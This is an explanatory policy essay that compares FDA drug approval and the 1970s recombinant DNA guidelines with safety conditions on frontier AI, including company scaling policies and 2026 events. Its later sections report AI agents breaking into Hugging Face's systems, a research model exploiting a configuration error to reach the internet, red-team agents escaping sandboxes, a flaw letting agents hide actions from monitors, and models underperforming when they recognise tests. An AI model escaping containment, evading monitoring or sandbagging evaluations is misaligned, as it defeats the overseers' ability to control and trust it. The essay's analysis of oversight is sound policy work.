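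Better evidence came after 1992, when companies began paying fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. But in the same year Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than others. Both studies concern how fast officials read the evidence, so they help little in deciding how much evidence companies should have to collect.

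How strict drug approval should be depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that for late-stage pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, the FDA should accept about a 28% chance of approving a useless drug, compared with the usual 2.5%. Regulators have a personal reason to be stricter, because they take the blame for people harmed by a drug they approved, while most of those who died waiting for one can't be identified.

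Javorsky, who supports an FDA for AI, concedes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and partly blames regulators' caution. But the fall began before the 1962 amendments and continued after reviews became faster, so regulation is unlikely to be the main cause.

Companies still need the FDA's approval before they can sell a drug, but the agency has recently relaxed some of its standards. In 2025 it announced plans to phase out some animal tests, and began offering selected companies decisions within one or two months. It also proposed a way to approve treatments tailored to a few patients with a very rare disease, based on a plausible biological mechanism and good results in those patients. In February 2026 its leaders said that they would normally require one large trial with supporting evidence, instead of the traditional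 two.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether governments could regulate AI as they do drugs. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a further activity, such as selling, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The regulator must be able to refuse, so requiring a company to report its test results is not enough. The power to refuse makes firms test more. It also gives them a reason to behave well even after approval, since most of a drug company's future profits depend on products it has yet to submit.

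They list six conditions that help this work for drugs, and doubt that frontier models yet satisfy them.

The regulator first needs a clearly defined product to approve. A drug's molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so officials can combine results from thousands of patients. Developers and their customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may change its risks, so somebody has to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. A rejected model can also be more dangerous than a rejected drug, because someone could steal it and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for data centres.

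The regulator also has to know which firms to regulate. The main AI developers are well known, but the companies that build products on their models are more numerous and often lack the expertise or access to test them properly.

Carpenter and Ezell think the comparison fits worst on testing. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. They have studied liver damage for decades and can measure how often it happens and how often it kills. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms that people fear from AI, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Developers can pay people to look for faults by attacking a model, but those people mostly try what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that American financial institutions passed before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better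 in tests than in use.

Even a good test doesn't help a regulator who doesn't know whether the company ran it. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and registration with the FDA, so they are hard to hide. AI developers test their models privately and keep inconsistent records. Even with drugs, regulators can struggle to get studies finished once a product is on sale. By 2013, companies had completed 26 of 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

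Developing a drug in secret is difficult too, and selling it secretly is harder, because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must pay. Training a frontier model is easier to detect than most software development, because it takes so much computing power that the owners of data centres could notice. Detection will become harder if better algorithms let small groups train such models with less computing power, or if developers move to countries with weaker rules.

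The last condition is an industry and professions that make the other conditions possible. A few large firms are easier to watch than thousands of small ones, and the rising cost of training may keep the number of AI developers low. But AI has nothing like the medical profession, whose members are trained and licensed, and can be sued if they misuse a product.

Carpenter and Ezell warn against reading any of this as an "impossibility result". Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and regulators at first had no general power to refuse approval. AI regulators could learn to run strict rules by starting with lighter ones, such as registration and incident reports. Policy can also converge on stricter standards, as it did when European drug regulators moved closer to America's. But they admit that this gradual approach has a weakness if the worst risks are real, because the world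 might not recover from the accident that prompts it to regulate.

### The dispute over an FDA for AI

*Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, makes one of the fullest cases for borrowing from the FDA. It proposes that developers of the most capable models should have to prove safety at approval gates, including one before release, and that regulators and independent auditors should have access throughout a model's life. Javorsky adds that a product is much harder to control once it is on the market. A published model is harder to recall than Massengill's bottles, which inspectors could search for one by one, because nobody can collect every copy.

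The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the technology industry, also considers approval before sale potentially the strongest point to intervene, since that is when a company most needs the regulator's agreement. It neither supports nor opposes a new agency. Its most interesting argument is that companies learned much more about how their drugs worked because the FDA would not let them sell the drugs otherwise. A similar rule might make AI developers investigate systems they do not understand. It would also require them to prove their systems' benefits, which people in today's debate mostly take for granted.

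The history of drugs only partly answers the objection that nobody knows how to test AI well enough, because the legal demand for evidence did not create the method for producing it. British researchers published a randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948, fourteen years before Congress required controlled trials. The law made companies use a method that already existed, and many then improved it. No one has yet found a comparable method for showing that a superintelligence is safe.

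The opponents think a single approval agency would be the wrong institution. In R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson point out that the United States has never had a general regulator for computers or software. Judging an AI system that helps drive a car requires different expertise from judging one that writes music, and existing agencies already have much of that expertise. An agency with authority over every use of AI would regulate most of the economy. It might also end up serving the largest companies, which could help write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. AI Now shares some of this worry, and notes that the FDA depends on fees from the firms it reviews.

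Thierer and Chilson also argue that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them. The FDA has partly solved this for medical devices that use AI by letting companies submit a plan of future changes for approval along with the device. That works when a company can specify the changes in advance, but doing so is harder when a model's next version may have abilities its developer did not expect.

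R Street would regulate each application separately, and AI Now agrees that FDA-style checks fit best at that level, because a regulator can ask whether a particular product does a particular job safely. But a superintelligence might escape control during testing, before anyone had turned it into a product. To prevent that, a regulator would have to decide whether to approve the underlying model, and AI Now thinks it may be impossible to identify all the model's possible harms in advance.

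## Recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of American biologists set a safety condition on experiments in their own laboratories. Nobody had been hurt, no law required them to stop, and there was not yet anything to sell. Drug regulators step in much later in development, once a company has something to try on people.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA so that its ends stick to other pieces cut in the same way. A scientist can use them to join a toad's gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. The bacterium's descendants then inherit the gene. Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, many strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria. A toxin gene or a piece of a tumour virus might therefore spread among people after one laboratory worker swallowed a drop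 of culture.

### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. But other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Berg met a few colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and their letter appeared in the journal *Science* that July.

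The letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

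According to the letter, the pause could end once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate methods of preventing the new molecules from spreading. The second option did not require anyone to show that an organism was harmless, as long as it could not escape.

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and mostly chose the second option. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched its estimated risk. They expected these estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so the precautions would start strict and change as people learned more. A few experiments would have to wait, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

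The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and banned the deliberate release of any recombinant organism. They were binding only on research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but a scientist who ignored them could lose a grant. In Europe, scientific advisers let each country choose between the American guidelines and a British set, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

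### Two kinds of containment

Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. The guidelines defined four levels of it. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft study of the guidelines' environmental impact, estimated the cost of each level.

| Level | Main requirements | Added cost in 1976 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench | None to speak of |
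| P2 | Limited access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that throws up a lot of fine spray | Little, since most laboratories had the equipment |
| P3 | A separate laboratory with air flowing inward, and cabinets for all work with open vessels | $5,000 per cabinet, and about $200 per square foot for new ventilation |
| P4 | A sealed building or zone with airlocks, showers and gas-tight glove boxes | About $750,000 for two small laboratory rooms |

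Biological containment relies on organisms that can hardly live outside the laboratory. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that the lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with plasmids that cannot transfer themselves to other bacteria. K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy gut, though it can pass through alive. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid until the foreign DNA had at most a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 systems had to pass further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

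Riskier experiments needed higher levels of both physical and biological containment, so that one could make up for a failure of the other. These two barriers were much less likely to fail together than two backup systems at a nuclear plant, which a single flood can disable. A broken flask or a careless technician might let a weakened bacterium escape, but would not make it any better able to survive outside the lab.

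An NIH calculation suggests why walls and cabinets might not be enough. In a hypothetical low-risk experiment, a bacterium has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping, a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving if it escapes, and a 1 in a million chance of establishing itself if it survives. Its overall chance of establishing itself is therefore one in a trillion. But a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about one of them would be expected to do so. It would do harm only if it also reached other organisms in sufficient numbers and made enough of a dangerous protein, and NIH had no way to estimate those probabilities. Scientists could measure the chance of survival, and using a weaker bacterium would reduce it.

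### Chi-1776

Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, volunteered at Asilomar to build a strain of *E. coli* that would destroy itself if it escaped. He named it chi-1776, for the bicentennial of American independence. The strain required diaminopimelic acid, an ingredient of its cell wall that mammals do not make, and thymine, which it needed to copy its DNA. Bile salts, which are plentiful in the intestine, killed it.

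Curtiss combined many defects because a chance mutation can undo one of them. Between one cell in 10 million and one in a billion regained its resistance to bile salts, so that defect alone might not have met the limit of one in 100 million. But a resistant cell would still lack the nutrients it needed.

The limit was also easy to test. By the 3/*n* rule, if none of 300 million bacteria survive, the survival rate is below one in 100 million with 95% confidence. That many bacteria fit in less than a millilitre of dense culture, whereas the equivalent test for an airliner would take centuries of flying. Curtiss could also test the strain before anybody had put a dangerous gene in it. However, such tests take place in laboratory conditions "designed to represent the natural environment", in the words of *Appendix I* of a later version of the National Institutes of Health's guidelines, and the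 designers may overlook something.

NIH had certified chi-1776 for use with two plasmids by January 1977. Later experiments supported the decision. The strain failed to colonize the guts of germ-free mice and rats, which had no bacteria of their own to compete with it. In *Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776*, Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss (1980) also checked whether it might infect patients in a hospital near a laboratory, and found that serum from both healthy and sick people killed it readily.

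### How long the work waited

Most experiments were on hold for the seven months between the letter and Asilomar. Those that needed an EK2 strain could not begin until NIH certified one, about two and a half years after the letter, and experiments on the prohibited list were delayed longer. Finding a suitable laboratory for a permitted experiment could also be difficult. NIH counted fewer than 30 facilities in the United States that might meet the P4 requirements. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard went to Porton Down, a former germ-warfare laboratory in England, to attempt to clone the human insulin gene, because the experiment required P4 containment.

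The delay also tempted people to break the rules. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

The delay probably did little harm to patients. The biotechnology company Genentech avoided the restrictions on human DNA by building the insulin gene from chemicals, and had bacteria making human insulin in 1978. The FDA approved the product in 1982, and until then people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle. The delay's effect on basic research is harder to judge, though NIH accepted that its rules would "retard progress" there.

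### Was the caution unnecessary?

NIH substantially revised the guidelines in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months for several years. Most experiments with E. coli K-12 are now exempt from committee review, according to the University of Utah's guidance for its researchers.

Several discoveries had made the original fears less plausible. In 1977 infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, largely agreed that K-12 could not easily be turned into an epidemic germ. The same year, other scientists found that animal genes contain long interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove. A bacterium that picked up a random piece of animal DNA was therefore less likely to make a working protein from it. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, of NIH, then tried to produce the feared accident by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into chi-1776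 and giving mice the live bacteria by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected.

Curtiss had supported the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine says he came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and asked for looser rules. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later called the moratorium a mistake.

Watson was right that the hazards were much smaller than feared, and some of the evidence would have arrived without any special caution. Biologists already knew that K-12 did badly in the gut, and they discovered the interruptions in animal genes through ordinary research. But nobody could be sure of the hazards in 1974, and the good outcome does not prove that assuming it would have been sensible. Martin and Rowe's experiment also owed a good deal to the rules, since they did it in a P4 laboratory with a strain that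 Curtiss had built to meet the guidelines.

Most of the evidence that justified relaxing the rules came from experiments that scientists did under containment after the pause ended. The pause gave them time to agree on what the containment should be. So this history supports waiting until containment is ready, but gives less support to the idea that researchers can learn that a technology is safe without working on it.

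In December 2024, 38 scientists went further than the 1974 letter by asking that nobody make mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. These hypothetical organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had themselves worked towards creating them.

### Who made the rules, and what they left out

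The scientists who wanted to do the experiments had most of the say in judging how dangerous they were. At first, only a small circle of researchers took part in the debate, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. Even in July 1976, after NIH had taken over, 13 of the 14 members of its advisory committee were scientists. One was Curtiss, even though the committee advised on whether to certify strains like his. NIH, which also funded the research it was regulating, acknowledged that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

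Outsiders did gain some influence. NIH held a public hearing before it issued the guidelines. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to halt experiments at the higher containment levels, and a panel of residents spent months questioning experts. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions, which suggests that the scientists' conclusions did not depend entirely on self-interest. Congress considered extending the rules to private companies but never did, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

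The other complaint is that the organisers dealt only with accidents. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the public often associated recombinant DNA with altering human beings, which the guidelines did not address. NIH's impact study gave the subject a few paragraphs and recommended broad discussion elsewhere. The narrow agenda had an advantage, because 150 people could agree on safety cabinets and plasmids in four days but would probably not have agreed on questions about human nature.

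Leaving out weapons was more serious. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), and American officials assured the scientists that it banned weapons made with recombinant DNA. But the convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union had joined it but secretly ran a large weapons programme, in which scientists genetically engineered germs to resist antibiotics. That was one of the first things people had been asked not to do in the 1974 letter. Containment rules depend on people wanting to prevent an escape, so they do little to stop a government that intends to use what it makes.

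### Rules inside the laboratory

The guidelines governed how scientists made and kept an organism, whether or not anyone planned to sell it. A rule for AI could similarly apply to a developer's internal deployment of a model, which would cover some of the harm models can do while still being tested.

In the rules for other hazardous industries, Stix and colleagues found three common themes: assessing and limiting risks, sharing safety information with selected outsiders, and restricting who may use the material. American law demands permission at a different point in each of the three fields they considered closest to AI:

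- **Dangerous germs and toxins.** A laboratory must register with the government before it may hold anything on an official list, and its staff must pass a security check. Some experiments need separate approval, including adding certain kinds of drug resistance.
- **New chemicals.** A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical commercially, and wait for its decision. Small quantities used only for research are exempt if the laboratory meets certain conditions.
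- **Pesticides.** Tests in a laboratory or greenhouse generally need no permit, but field trials on more than ten acres do. For some genetically engineered microbes, a company must notify the agency before even a small field trial.

The law gives researchers more freedom with chemicals and pesticides while the quantities are small or the tests are indoors. But certain germs are so dangerous, even in a single vial, that researchers need permission before they can possess them. Under a rule like the one for chemicals and pesticides, a developer might test a model freely on isolated computers but need permission before connecting it to the internet or letting it work on the company's systems, which is more like a field trial.

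Stix and colleagues recommend that companies check a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, before using it internally. They also recommend limiting which employees may use the most capable models and having two oversight bodies within each company. The oversight bodies resemble the biohazard committees that NIH required at each university, though those committees also had to answer to NIH. Outside supervision may not always require new legislation. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include more than public or commercial release.

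Enforcement would be harder for AI, however. NIH could make university scientists follow its guidelines because it paid for their research. The largest AI companies pay for their own, so a government regulating them would need a penalty other than withdrawing funding.

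## Safety conditions on advanced AI since 2023

AI companies began making their own safety promises in 2023, and by 2026 Congress still had not given any agency the power to block a frontier model. The companies therefore wrote most of the conditions themselves, decided whether they had met them, and could change them. By contrast, the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 had federal guidelines within two years.

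### If-then commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each policy has an if-then form. The company names a dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests its models, typically during training and both before and after release. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have suitable safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards are too weak, the company stops developing or releasing the model.

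A policy based on a capability threshold uses two standards of proof. Below the threshold, the developer can proceed with a model unless a test finds a danger, but above it the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. The stricter standard applies only if the tests detect that a model has crossed the threshold, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability.

Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. As with levels P1 to P4 in the recombinant DNA guidelines, the precautions increase with the estimated risk. But a biologist could look up the required level before starting an experiment, whereas an AI company has to train a model at least partly before it can test which level applies.

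OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, which could create new ways of causing severe harm, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. These conditions cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A risk gets a threshold only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that two other risks, a model copying itself without help and a model undermining its own safeguards, did not yet meet the criteria, and planned to research them instead. Both are central to the fear of losing control of a superintelligence, so some of the dangers that matter most to the precondition claim had no threshold.

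### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy implied that it would pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

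Accounts differ on how strict Anthropic's old promise was. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a rule to stop training unless the company could be certain that its AI would be safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's version fits the quoted wording better, because Anthropic had promised to carry out a set of procedures, which it could do without being certain that its AI would be safe.

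Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Semafor reports that one executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds a second reason, the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

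Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

Anthropic was in effect denying the fourth premise of the precondition argument, that everyone able to build the system will wait. Its reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause constrains a company only when it is under pressure to keep going, and Anthropic withdrew this one when the pressure came. The episode is better evidence that voluntary promises are fragile than that pausing is pointless.

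Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. But developers still write their own frameworks, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one document for the California law and kept its own policy alongside it.

### The executive order of June 2026

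President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, but it did not let officials block a model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

The administration returned to the idea in the spring of 2026. According to the accounting firm EY, it announced on 5 May that several leading developers had agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, access to their models before release. That month Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the administration's planned review to drug approval. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives beside him, but cancelled hours beforehand.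 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from the lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns. Trump's own explanation, quoted by PBS, was that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

President Trump signed a revised order without ceremony on 2 June. It invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a government security review before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the draft proposed a 90-day review and the final order allows 30 days. BGR concedes that some people may object to the length, but calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point. Steptoe's *President Trump issues executive order on advanced AI review* says participating companies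 can expect some incentives and nobody faces a mandatory barrier. It also notes that the order does not define the "covered frontier models" subject to review.

Hassett's FDA comparison was misleading even before Trump cancelled the signing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, both the May draft and the June order state that they do not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Carpenter and Ezell treat the power to refuse as the defining feature of approval regulation, so neither text would have created an FDA for AI.

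Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market while she asked for better evidence. An official reviewing a model under the June order can ask similar questions, but the developer can release the model anyway. The review may still be useful, because testers with access to government secrets might find a weakness that the developer would want to fix before release. Because the review relies on persuasion, it will have the least effect on developers with the most to gain from ignoring it.

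### OpenAI's two pauses

The order applies to release, but the most serious incident of 2026 happened before release. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards during development.

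OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The company held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained smaller models to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It also tightened the isolation of the computers on which models run code and extended its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity.

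Under its monitoring rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. A fast agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is the kind of delay that worried Wiener.

The large run went ahead on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The general version was set to refuse advanced hacking requests. OpenAI had applied its condition at the stage its policy named, and it alone judged whether it had met that condition.

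Despite the August improvements, a research model exploited a configuration error on about 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

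This pause produced safety work that would have been hard to do otherwise, which supports the third premise. But researchers did that work by running capable agents under containment and watching what they did, much as Martin and Rowe had done with recombinant bacteria. A halt that also prohibited running the models would have prevented this work.

OpenAI's evidence for resuming was fairly weak. The company said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit. Curtiss could measure his bacteria's chance of survival because bacteria do not look for new ways out, but nobody can similarly measure the chance that a more capable model will find a flaw that the current ones missed.

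Outside researchers had not confirmed the repairs either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI announced the next day that training had resumed, three weeks after the event.

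### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, three days before training resumed. The paper says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the method is immature for frontier AI. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, still described the debate about applying it to frontier AI as "nascent".

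A safety case for training seems hard to make before training begins, because there is no system to test. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by referring to "continuing" training. By the time reinforcement learning starts, a model has already learned to predict text in pretraining, and developers have saved copies of it along the way. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants these copies to attack the isolated environments in which training takes place, so that engineers can close any gaps before the model becomes more capable. Fermi's nightly measurements of the pile served a similar purpose, but they let him predict the layer at which it would become critical. OpenAI says new levels of capability bring "emergent complexity", so tests of one copy may not predict how the next will behave.

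The guidelines also say that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks and should check whether it can tell that it is being tested. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to raise its score by no longer writing down what it is really doing. Developers should keep records that agents cannot alter, and a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. These recommendations do not apply to deployment, whether inside or outside the company.

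Several senior managers would review each safety case. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists them as the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Letting any one reviewer block a run is stricter in one way than a majority vote of outside experts, but all the reviewers work for the company. The FAA, a public agency, let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, but it was at least supposed to check their work.

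OpenAI calls its safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company therefore proposed that a safety case should come before training while admitting that nobody yet knew how to write one to that standard.

On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI acknowledged holding the model back in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, which also describes a safety review at each step from research to internal use to release. This is the strongest example so far of a company applying a safety condition to its own finished product, even though this meant giving up a planned release. But the condition applied to release,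 so OpenAI had already trained and run the model when it discovered the problem.

### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Amodei thought this had been speeding up progress since the summer and could produce results faster than people could understand them. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

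He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. This pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His position is weaker than the precondition claim, as is Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance.

Amodei also explains why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. Models then had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" by comparison and believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a pause depends on its timing, because researchers need models advanced enough to be relevant but not so advanced that they can't be contained. Someone who wants a complete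 halt could accept this and reply that researchers now have suitable models, so they can stop building stronger ones.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators who work within each company with access much like an employee's, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, which would make safety a condition of release again. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic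 was preparing to go public at the time, and that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also doesn't specify a level of risk at which a company must stop.

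### Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks instead for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles. Companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or approved auditors would test the models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable. Companies would have to admit independent evaluators. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Finally, officials could stop a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety standard.

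The last principle restates Anthropic's old if-then promise but gives a government the role the company had. This fits the reason Anthropic gave in February, since a law would also bind its competitors. Such a law would also amount to a kind of prior approval that the June order expressly rules out. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats would control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and might pass such a bill, though the White House could resist it.

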